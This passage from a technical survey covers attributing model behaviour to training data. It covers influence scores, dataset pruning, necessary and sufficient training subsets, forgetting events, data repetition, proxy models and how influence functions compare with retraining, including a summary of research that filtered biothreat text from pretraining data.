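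In language model pretraining, adding up the scores of single examples predicts a subset's effect poorly, even for ordinary subsets of web text. *GRASP* tests this with a 50-million-parameter model, comparing predicted and measured rankings of training subsets on five benchmarks. TracIn, the best of the methods that add up single scores, reached an average rank correlation of 0.17. GRASP, which subtracts a penalty for similarity within the subset, reached 0.36. It also computes the single scores differently, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

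These results suggest that summed scores predict the effect of removing a small or varied group reasonably well, especially if the scores come from models trained on random subsets. They predict it poorly when the group contains most of the examples that can substitute for one another, when the model needs several pieces of information together, or when the model favors its answer by only a small margin. In those cases the experimenter has to remove the group and retrain.

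### Removing a whole subject

The same experiment can test whether a capability, rather than one prediction, depends on identifiable documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They selected documents by topic, without influence scores. They measured the capability with a public benchmark of harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

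The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical keywords. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the milder filter used a small trained classifier to recheck documents with such terms, and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. All models trained on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data repeated a little of it to reach this total, so shorter training cannot explain the results.

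O'Brien and colleagues had to choose the output carefully, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-way questions, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The researchers saw no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, which suggests that filtering had not just made the models worse overall.

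A model with a low score might still have the knowledge but not show it. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after ordinary training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of the facts. They could still answer questions when given a passage that contained the answer, so filtering had not removed their ability to use the facts.

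The experiment shows that the knowledge depended on documents that a keyword list can find. As with a flipping set, the removed documents give only an upper bound on how many must be removed. The strict filter deliberately removed too much, including harmless biology, and the experiment does not show which documents the model learned each fact from. Removing any one of them would probably have changed little, since others contain the same information.

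Filtering may not work for every kind of behavior. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than unfiltered models. They suggest that models learn precise facts from a small share of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests do not require specific knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. This remains a hypothesis, because the studies differ in their models, filters, tests and the behavior they tried to remove.

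## Whether training always needs the same small set of examples

A single prediction, or a model's knowledge of a subject, can depend on documents that an experimenter can find and remove. However, most of the evidence is against there being a small core of examples that every training run needs to reach the usual targets for overall accuracy. Some examples are consistently harder to learn than others, but training can usually reach these targets without any particular one of them.

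### Necessary and sufficient sets

The question has an answer only once the experimenter has fixed a training recipe and a target. The recipe has to say how long to train, because a smaller dataset gets fewer steps if the number of epochs stays the same. Write A(T) for the test accuracy of models trained with this recipe on a subset T of the full data S, averaged over seeds, and τ for the target. Then

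- T is sufficient if A(T) ≥ τ
- N is necessary if A(T) < τ for every T that contains no member of N

A single example is necessary if every sufficient set contains it, and the core consists of all such examples. A large set of examples can be necessary as a group even when the core is empty. For example, nobody can train an accurate digit classifier on only ten MNIST images, so the other 59,990 training images cannot all be removed, but that does not make any one of them necessary.

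The core is empty if two subsets with no examples in common both reach the target. A necessary example would have to belong to both subsets, so no single example is necessary.

Overlapping subsets that all reach the target can also rule out necessary examples, because a necessary example must be in every one of them. If each subset is a random 70% of the data, a given example is in all k subsets with probability 0.7ᵏ. With 50,000 examples and 31 subsets, fewer than one example on average is in all of them. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 CIFAR-100 models, each on a random 70% of the data, so each image was missing from the training data of about 1,200 models. The models' average accuracy was 72.3%, so no single image is necessary to reach 72%, although training on the full data gives 76.1%.

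A failed test proves much less, because both halves may miss the target simply for having too little data. Even if training on everything outside N fails, N may not be necessary, because a smaller subset of the remaining data could do better. In *Are all training examples equally valuable?*, Lapedriza, Bylinskii and colleagues (2013) found that a simple linear object detector did better with a chosen subset of the examples than with all of them, for all 20 types of object they tested. They chose the best subset size from the test results, which exaggerates the gain. A set can also be sufficient without its members being necessary. One of their selections included only three of 30 similar geese, and some of the other 27 could probably have taken their place.

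The target accuracy τ also needs to be somewhat below the full-data accuracy. If the two are equal and every additional example helps slightly, then every example is necessary and the question becomes trivial.

### Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) investigates whether two networks trained on different data could check each other in safety-critical equipment. Doran and Reif split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half and trained three versions of a convolutional network on each half. The networks store their weights and activations (the values passed between layers) in one or two bits.

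| Bits per weight and activation | First half | Second half | All 60,000 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 99.42% | 99.56% | 99.58% | 95.41% |
| 1 and 2 | 99.41% | 99.44% | 99.51% | 97.06% |
| 2 and 2 | 99.45% | 99.30% | 99.61% | 97.26% |

All six networks trained on half the data exceed 99%, so no MNIST image is necessary for a target of 99%. At 99.5%, the test is inconclusive, because no version reaches the target with both halves when trained on each separately. At 95%, 1,000 images are enough. If any other 1,000 would also be enough, MNIST contains 60 non-overlapping sets that are each sufficient for that target.

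Each figure appears to come from a single run, while the definition uses an average over seeds. Jordan's formula for the noise in test accuracy gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 points at an error rate of 0.5%. The formula is for tasks with two classes, so this estimate is rough. It still supports the result at 99%, since the weakest network is 0.3 points above that target, but the results at 99.5% could change with another seed.

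The answer also depends on whether the target is overall accuracy or one prediction. Feldman and Zhang found a few MNIST test images whose correct classification depended mainly on one training image. Such a training image can be necessary for that prediction but not for 99% accuracy.

### Support vectors

Support vector machines (SVMs) are classifiers for which a small set of examples does determine the result. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, a linear SVM chooses the boundary with the widest gap on either side. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it solves

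minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

where w and b define the boundary. The support vectors are the points that lie exactly on the edge of the gap, where the left side of the constraint equals 1. For all other points the constraint has room to spare. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no separate low regions, so dropping constraints that have room to spare does not change the solution. An experimenter can delete every other point and get exactly the same boundary. Lapedriza and colleagues express this by writing the classifier as a weighted sum of training examples in which only support vectors have non-zero weights.

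For example, take negative points at 0, 1 and 2 and positive points at 4, 6 and 7 on a line. The boundary is at 3, halfway between the support vectors at 2 and 4, and it stays there if we delete the other four points. Deleting the point at 2 moves the boundary to 2.5, and deleting the point at 4 moves it to 4. Both support vectors are therefore necessary, and together they are sufficient, to produce this exact solution, with the boundary at 3 and a gap of 1 on either side.

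The points at 2 and 4 are no longer necessary if the goal is accuracy rather than the exact solution. Suppose the test points are a negative one at 1.5 and a positive one at 4.5. Training on the points at 2 and 4 puts the boundary at 3, and training on the points at 1 and 6 puts it at 3.5. Both boundaries classify the test points correctly, though the two training sets share no points. A small set of examples can therefore determine the exact solution even when accuracy does not depend on any of them.

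### Removing examples that networks never forget

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, looked for a counterpart to support vectors in neural networks. They counted how often a network forgot each training example, which means classifying it correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. To save computation, they checked an example only when it appeared in a batch. If a network gets an image wrong, right, right, wrong and right on successive appearances, it has forgotten the image once. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never forgets it. They ranked examples by how often the network forgot them and put those it never learned at the top, as if it had forgotten them infinitely often.

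Toneva and colleagues then removed the least forgotten examples first and retrained from scratch. The table shows how much they could remove with little or no loss of accuracy.

| Dataset | Unforgettable images | Removed with accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with the pixels rearranged | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.6% | about 8% |

For the first three datasets, the middle column counts only images that were unforgettable with all five seeds. On CIFAR-10, removing a selected 35% of the images lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%, whereas removing images at random lowered it quickly. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which probably makes each image harder to replace.

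On MNIST, accuracy began to fall while many unforgettable images were still in the training set. These images therefore matter as a group, even though most of them can be removed without lowering accuracy.

A second experiment suggests that the forgettable images contain much of the information in the unforgettable ones. Toneva and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 forgettable and 5,000 unforgettable CIFAR-10 images, switching between the two groups every 20 epochs. The network's accuracy on the unforgettable images hardly fell while it trained on the forgettable ones, but it forgot many of the forgettable images while it trained on the unforgettable ones.

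The most forgotten examples are not always the most useful. Toneva and colleagues also removed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, choosing images that were forgotten more and more often. The damage grew at first but shrank for the most forgotten images, some of which may be outliers or have wrong labels. In CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten images all appeared in the training set under more than one label, so no network could learn them consistently.

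### Why studies disagree about redundancy

Birodkar, Mobahi and Bengio (2019), in *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets*, removed similar images instead of easy ones. They trained a network on all the data and used its last internal layer to measure how alike two images were. Within each class they grouped similar images, kept only the image closest to each group's center and retrained from scratch. Removing 10% of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet in this way did not lower accuracy, while removing a random 10% did. They found nothing to remove in CIFAR-100, where images in the same group differed about 7.5 times as much as in CIFAR-10.

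Vodrahalli, Li and Malik (2018), in *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?*, concluded by contrast that most images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are valuable. They ranked images by the size of their gradients at the end of training and kept those with the largest. On MNIST, this beat random selection once they kept more than about 3 to 5% of the data, and came close to full accuracy. Random selection was sometimes better on CIFAR-10, and clearly better on CIFAR-100 and for most subset sizes on ImageNet.

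Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, removed even more of CIFAR-10 than Toneva and colleagues. Their EL2N score measures how wrong a network is about a training example after a few epochs:

EL2N = E‖p − y‖

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and the average is over training runs. For a picture labelled "cat", probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox give √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.37. If the probabilities are instead 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the score is 1.31. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten runs, kept the highest-scoring examples and retrained with new seeds. They removed half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. They also removed a quarter of CIFAR-100, for which they report no loss of accuracy in one part of the paper and a drop of 1% in another.

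| Study | Examples kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toneva and colleagues | Most often forgotten | 30% removed | about 8% removed | not tested |
| Birodkar and colleagues | One from each group of similar images | 10% removed | no redundancy found | 10% removed |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Largest final gradients | no clear gain over random | worse than random | mostly worse than random |
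| Paul and colleagues | Largest early errors | 50% removed | 25% removed, with a loss of up to 1% | not tested |

These results are compatible, because the gradient rule's failure to find a sufficient subset doesn't show that none exists. The other three studies each found one, which proves that the remaining images are unnecessary as a group for that study's target. Their successes are therefore stronger evidence than the gradient rule's failure.

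The studies disagree mostly because they select examples by different rules. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the images with the largest gradients came disproportionately from a few classes and that some seemed to be outliers. Birodkar and colleagues add that ranking by gradient keeps both of two near-duplicates if both have large gradients. Their own method deletes one of the two and treats each class separately, so no class disappears.

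The studies also differ in how much data they removed and what they counted as success. Toneva and colleagues removed a moderate share of the examples and looked for accuracy comparable to training on the full data. Vodrahalli and colleagues mainly tested whether their chosen subset beat a random one, including when the subsets were very small. Removing 30% of a dataset can leave accuracy intact even if every known selection rule loses accuracy when only a tenth of the data is left.

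Paul and colleagues report in their corrected paper that scores computed before training are poor at identifying which examples to keep. They had originally reported that a related score, based on gradient size, could do this. In *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), Kirsch traced that result to a software bug, but the paper's other results held up.

### Hard examples alone are not enough

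Training on only the hardest examples fails badly when few examples are kept, which suggests that they don't form a core. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) reports that two rules for selecting examples by difficulty beat random selection when less than 70% of the data was removed, but did far worse than random selection when 90% was removed.

| Tenth of the data kept | Test accuracy |
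|---|---|
| Most often forgotten | 34.03% |
| Lowest average margin during training | 28.06% |
| Random | 79.04% |

The paper attributes this to poor coverage, and Paul and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a sharp drop in their own results. If most test images are ordinary cats and dogs, a training set of only odd ones misses much of what the test covers. A random tenth still contains every common type of image in roughly the right proportion. Pruning studies therefore need to compare their selection with a random one of the same size as well as with the full dataset, and above a certain removal rate the random selection is the more important comparison.

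Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is. They studied a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, trained on labels produced by another perceptron. They first trained a classifier briefly to measure each example's distance from the boundary between classes, then kept a fixed share of the examples and trained a new classifier on them. With many examples per weight, keeping those closest to the boundary worked much better than choosing at random. With few examples per weight, it worked worse than random, and keeping the easiest examples, those farthest from the boundary, worked best. The easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, and the hard ones help only after the model has learned that. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal.

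The same image can be among the best to keep when pruning a large dataset and among the worst to keep when pruning a small one. This is strong evidence against a fixed core of hard examples that training always needs.

The same theory predicts that pruning can greatly reduce the data needed for a given accuracy. When a fixed share of the examples is kept, the error first falls exponentially as the dataset grows, then only in inverse proportion to its size. Keeping a smaller share of a larger dataset extends the exponential phase. This requires a good ranking of the examples, and most of the ten rankings that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet performed poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting examples by their individual scores is generally unsuitable when 30% of the data or less remains.

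Recent methods have not removed much more of ImageNet than earlier ones. Sorscher and colleagues mention earlier work that removed 10 to 20% without reducing accuracy. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) removed 25% and stayed within 0.5% of full-data accuracy with an 18-layer network. Its method scores images by how their loss changes during training, and its result matched those of two other recent methods.

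### Whether the same examples rank highest each time

Difficulty rankings are much more repeatable than leave-one-out scores. In the experiments by Toneva and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the numbers of forgetting events from two seeds had an average correlation of 0.892. The correlation between the total over five seeds and the total over another five was 0.976. The earlier formula for averaging over runs gives the same figure if the noise is independent between runs. K and Søgaard's leave-one-out scores had a correlation of only 0.043 between runs with different initial weights.

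*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.95 for its own score, but this figure is inflated because it compares one run with the average of five runs that include it. If the noise is independent, the correlation between two separate runs is about 0.88, close to the result for forgetting events. *Coresets from Trajectories* reports that its scores differ by less than 0.00001 on average between seeds. We can't tell how stable this makes the ranking without knowing how widely the scores vary across images.

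Two rankings can be highly correlated and still place many individual examples differently. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained a 20-layer network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared several difficulty scores. They averaged each score over five runs and compared the resulting ranking with one from five other runs. Depending on the score, the median image moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3 to 10% of the dataset. When they split the data into an easier and a harder half, 5 to 20% of the images changed halves, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings. The scores of harder images generally varied more from run to run, so a rule that keeps the hardest images is often choosing among those it ranks least reliably.

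The different scores mostly measure the same thing. Kwok and colleagues found that one common dimension of difficulty explained about 85% of the variation between them.

Results across architectures seem to conflict. Paul and colleagues describe the ranking of examples as a property of the dataset, because scores from one network worked for pruning another's training data. Toneva and colleagues used forgetting events from an 18-layer network to remove 30% of CIFAR-10, and a much wider network trained on the rest performed almost as well as with all the data. However, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the images with the largest gradients in two different networks overlapped only slightly, though more than expected by chance. Kwok and colleagues found that the difficulty of many images differed between architectures by a statistically significant amount, and they could distinguish two families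 of network using the scores of only eight images.

This is probably because pruning doesn't require close agreement between rankings. When an experimenter keeps 70% of the data, two networks' rankings can differ on thousands of images and both networks can still do well with the same selection. Comparing only the few highest-ranked images is a much stricter test. The rankings agree well enough for moderate pruning, but the small set at the top is not the same for every network.

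### Difficulty does not imply necessity

Even a stable ranking would not show that each top example is necessary. Suppose a training set contains ten photos of buses taken from above, all equally hard, and a network needs any five of them to recognize such buses. All ten will rank near the top with every seed. Removing all ten makes the network fail, but removing any five or fewer does not.

To test whether training always needs the same small set of examples, an experimenter can randomly split the set K of highest-ranked examples into K₁ and K₂, then train without K₁ and, separately, without K₂, averaging each result over seeds. If the model reaches the target in both cases, no single member of K is necessary, because each is missing from one of the two training sets. Training without all of K then shows whether the examples are necessary as a group.

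Toneva and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design, removing 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time. Ten separate groups of 5,000 cover the whole training set, so every image is missing from one of ten training sets. If the target allows the largest of the ten losses, no single image is necessary to reach it.

The ranking can also change after a removal. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, deleting the most exposed images exposed others that had been safe. A list of important examples from the full dataset may therefore be wrong for the pruned one.

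### Repeating a small random set

A small set could also matter because the network sees its members more often. *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The models learned three mathematical tasks from generated examples. In the first, a model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. Its score was how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it could predict correctly.

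Charton and Kempe chose a random set of S examples and drew each training example from that set with probability p, and otherwise from the rest of the data. Over T draws, each member of the small set appears pT/S times on average. With S = 50,000, p = 0.25 and T = 600 million, each appears about 3,000 times, while each of the other 100 million examples appears about 4.5 times. Models trained this way predicted 69 divisors correctly. Models trained without the extra repetition predicted 27, although one figure caption in the paper has 37.

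Repetition also helped on the other tasks. One was to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. None of 30 models learned this from examples they saw only once, but with 2.5 million repeated examples mixed in, 58% of 26 models reached 99% accuracy. The third task was to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. For 10 × 10 matrices, 9 of 105 models learned it with repetition, compared with none of 5 without. This last comparison is weak because even if models without repetition succeeded at the same rate of 9 in 105, all five would fail about two times in three.

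Charton and Kempe chose the repeated examples for the divisor task in several deliberate ways to see whether the choice mattered. The table gives the number of divisors predicted correctly for four combinations of S and p.

| Repeated set | 50,000, p = 0.25 | 150,000, p = 0.25 | 150,000, p = 0.5 | 500,000, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 59.4 |
| Both numbers at most 1,000 | 61.2 | 67.5 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
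| Only the easiest divisors | 54.2 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 30.1 |
| No pairs with divisor 1 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| More small numbers and more large divisors | 62.2 | 71.7 | 66.5 | 72.6 |

The best deliberate choice beat the best random one by only 3.2 divisors, and most deliberate choices did worse than the best random one. Charton and Kempe conclude that choosing the examples has at best a marginal effect. This is fair for the final score but understates the effect on speed. With the choice in the last row, the fastest model needed 88 million training examples to reach 60 divisors, compared with 373 million for the fastest model with a random set. The first figure is the best of 20 models and the second is the best of 12, but that difference in the number of models is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. However, this choice changes the mix of problems in the repeated set, so the speedup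 doesn't show that any particular example matters.

The repeated set could change during a run with little effect on the results. In one variant, Charton and Kempe replaced it with new examples once the model had seen each member a certain number of times. With sets of 250,000 and p = 0.25, models that changed sets after 25 to 100 repetitions predicted 61 to 63 divisors, about as many as with a fixed set. Mixing repeated and new examples in the same batch did matter, because no model predicted more than 15 divisors when they were in separate batches.

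Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, offer an explanation for why small datasets can speed up learning. In a two-layer network, the first layer learns slowly while the second layer's weights are small. Chance imbalances in a random sample of N examples push these weights with a strength of about 1/√N. In the case the paper analyzes, the true pattern pushes them with a strength of only about 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the chance imbalances are roughly ten times as strong. Training repeatedly on the same sample pushes the weights in the same direction each time, so they grow quickly and the first layer starts learning sooner.

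They tested this on a task where each example has 20 inputs of +1 or −1 and the label is the product of six of them. A network trained on the full dataset at each step learned the task in 1,500 steps from 16,384 examples, but needed over 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible examples. Training first on a small set with random labels, then on the large set with correct ones, gave a similar speed-up. The random labels contained no information about the task, so the speed-up couldn't have come from learning part of the task in the first phase. Adjusting the initial weights of each layer removed the small dataset's advantage. These results are good evidence for the explanation on simple tasks, but they don't directly explain why Charton and Kempe needed mixed batches.

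### Small sets and repetition in language models

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for small random sets when training language models on worked solutions to problems. They started from models already trained on large amounts of text and kept training at 51,200 steps. The table gives the average score on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

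| Solutions | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Much of the gain seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of them after one epoch on the largest set and 89% after 32 epochs on a smaller one. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate for a single epoch on the largest set, so that choice doesn't favor repetition.

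Another of their experiments works as a disjoint-subset test. They trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on 400 solutions with correct final answers and a second copy on 400 with incorrect final answers, each for 16 epochs. A different model had written all the solutions. The average score was 31.6% with the correct solutions and 34.2% with the incorrect ones. Both scores were above 25% and the two sets shared no solutions, so no single solution is necessary to reach 25%. The difference between the scores may be noise, as each competition has only 30 problems. The result applies only to this last stage of training, because both copies started with the same knowledge.

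Repetition is less useful in the initial training of language models. Liu and colleagues do not expect small datasets to speed up learning from most real text, which has less structure than their tasks and already contains many near-duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) finds that when a fixed pool of documents is repeated among others that appear once, the damage to the model depends on both the size of the pool and the number of repetitions.

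The harm from repetition also depends on the subject. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the total amount of high-quality text the same and replaced some of the unique text with repeats. More unique text always gave a lower loss. Training four times on a quarter as much mathematical text raised the loss only slightly. For Wikipedia text, two repetitions raised the loss little, but more repetitions raised it substantially. A likely reason is that the same mathematical methods recur in many texts, while a fact in an encyclopedia may appear in only one or two articles.

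## Checking cheaper estimates against retraining

Few people can do hundreds or thousands of training runs to find out what an example contributed, so some researchers repeat only part of training or train a smaller model. Others estimate the effect from gradients without retraining. All of these estimates need checking against full retraining, at least on a task small enough to make that practical.

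### Retraining only the last layer

When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network, they missed at least 99.8% of the memorized images in CIFAR-100, because the frozen layers had already been trained on every image.

A shortcut that repeats only part of training can measure an example's effect only on that part. Retraining the last layer is the correct test for someone who downloads a network and trains only a new last layer on their own images. That layer is usually a logistic regression, which has a single best solution when large weights are penalized, so training noise largely disappears.

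Retraining to check 20 randomly chosen images would have exposed the problem on CIFAR-100. Full retraining gives 36% of the images a memorization score above 0.25, so about seven of the 20 should exceed that value, while the shortcut would probably have found none.

### Small models in place of large ones

Another way to save computation is to run the experiment on a smaller model, called a proxy. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large language models similarly. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from automatic data selection. They compared the models' losses on six test sets.

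Proxies with 57 million parameters used 175 times less computation than the largest models, but their losses generally correlated with the large models' losses across datasets. Proxies with 40 million parameters used 370 times less computation, and the correlation remained high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions. The two sizes agreed on most individual queries in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but agreed less well on those in SQuAD.

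A small proxy model can be informative about a large model even if it cannot do the task. On two multiple-choice tests, small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still correlated with the large model's.

These experiments replaced whole datasets, which changes a model far more than deleting one text. Each correlation also uses only ten datasets. The results are good evidence for using proxies to compare data sources, but weak evidence that single examples have the same influence at every size.

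Khaddaj and colleagues ran a test on images that comes closer to measuring the effect of single examples. They used small networks to score every training image, then added up the scores to predict the outputs of a large network trained on random subsets. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.21 when the scores came from the large network itself and 0.19 when they came from a network 1,000 times smaller. The small drop is encouraging, but the scores were so inaccurate at every size that the test could easily miss a real difference between small and large networks.

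For a fixed compute budget, retraining a smaller proxy model measures an example's effect more precisely, but on a slightly different model. Training the 760-million-parameter model twice, once with an example and once without, takes as much compute as training the 57-million-parameter model 350 times. Two large runs can't separate a small effect from training noise, while 350 small runs can detect an effect of about 15 percentage points on a query that the model gets right half the time.

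### Training a finished model further

Someone who has only the final weights can train the model a little more with and without the example, as Wei and colleagues propose, and compare the results. If the extra training takes 1% as long as the original run, testing 50 deletions with 20 seeds each takes about as much compute as ten full runs. Because all the runs start from the same trained weights, they should differ less from one another than runs from scratch.

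Wei and colleagues note that further training and retraining give essentially the same result for a model with a single best solution. The results can differ greatly for a neural network, because a little extra training may not undo an example's earlier effect.

Further training still takes too much compute to apply to every example. Wei and colleagues propose it mainly as a reference for gradient-based methods, most of which are variants of influence functions.

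### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates the effect of a deletion from the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights. Suppose the weights θ minimize the average loss over n training examples. Write g_z for the gradient of the loss on the example z, g_q for the gradient of the loss on the query, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The derivation has four steps:

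1. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Without z, the remaining gradients add up to −g_z/n after division by n, so θ is no longer the minimum.
2. Moving the weights by a small amount δ changes the average gradient by about Hδ.
3. The new minimum is where this change cancels the imbalance. That requires Hδ = g_z/n, so δ = H⁻¹g_z/n.
4. Moving the weights by δ changes the loss on the query by about g_qᵀδ.

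Putting these together gives

influence(z, q) ≈ (1/n) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

with a positive value for a helpful example, as before. The estimate needs one trained model and no retraining.

The five-point regression from the first section shows how large the error can be even for a simple model. Step 2 uses the curvature of the full data, which still includes the deleted point. For least squares, the estimated change in the line is therefore the true change multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. The outlier has a leverage of 0.6, so the formula predicts that deleting it will raise the slope from 0.24 to 0.94, while the true slope after deletion is 2. With a leverage of 0.001, the error would be 0.1% of the true change.

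For a network with 124 million parameters, H has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids computing H. Its method finds s = H⁻¹g_q for the query using only products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. The score of a training example z is then sᵀg_z/n.

LiSSA finds s by starting from s = g_q and repeatedly replacing s with g_q + (I − H)s. With a single weight, g_q = 1 and H = 0.5, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. For neural networks, H may have no inverse, so researchers add a small number λ to its diagonal, a step called damping. To simplify the problem further, EK-FAC approximates H with much smaller matrices for each layer, and TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections.

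### Why influence functions can disagree with retraining

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by removing training images one at a time and retraining. For a logistic regression on MNIST, they picked a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on its loss, positive or negative. The actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates. They repeated the test with 100 images and a neural network of 2,616 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes.

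The network result is weaker evidence than it looks. Koh and Liang started each retraining from the already trained weights and ran it for 30,000 steps, so they measured the effect of removal on further training. They also tested only the images with the largest estimated effects. Among those images, estimates only need the correct signs to correlate highly with the retraining results.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, also retrained from scratch. For logistic regression, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured effects. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.03. They divide the disagreement into five parts:

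- Warm start: the formula describes a small move from the trained weights, while retraining starts from the initial ones.
- Proximity: damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- Non-convergence: training usually stops before the minimum, so some of the measured change comes from training for longer.
- Linearization: the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
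- Solver error: methods such as LiSSA compute H⁻¹g_q only approximately.

The first three were the largest in every task they tried, from regression to a small language model. These are differences between two quantities rather than errors in computing either one. Bae and colleagues therefore define the quantity that influence functions do estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the change in the model when the weights move from their trained values θ_s to the θ that minimizes

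(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ_s, xᵢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

D measures the difference between two sets of outputs, so the first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to θ_s. Together, the terms are meant to make the model forget z while changing as little else as possible.

The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured effects for five networks trained on MNIST.

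| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is strong evidence that influence functions estimate the PBRF well. The first column is harder to interpret because Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 random examples per network and retrained once for each. Two unrelated lists of 20 numbers typically correlate at about ±0.23 by chance, so most values in this column are compatible with zero. The change measured from a single retraining is also mostly training noise, so the experiment does not show how well influence functions would predict an average over hundreds of runs.

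Bae and colleagues suggest the PBRF as an alternative reference, since it also helps to find mislabeled examples. That is reasonable for cleaning data, but the PBRF does not help determine whether a model would have learned a fact without a certain document, because it starts from a model that has already learned the fact.

Wei and colleagues reach a similar view of gradient methods in a different way. Treating the loss as linear near the final weights makes the effect of a little further training proportional to g_qᵀg_z, a score known as Grad-Dot. Including the curvature gives influence functions. In their experiments, Grad-Dot and similar scores sometimes predicted the effect well at first, but their predictions grew worse as training continued. Influence functions were more stable over longer training, but never matched the best results of the simpler scores.

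Sharp corners in the loss cause another kind of failure. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, whose loss on an example is a straight line up to a corner and flat beyond it. The second derivative doesn't show how close an example is to the corner, so the formula greatly overestimated the effects. When they slightly rounded the corner in the formula, without changing the trained model, the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95.

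### Following every training step

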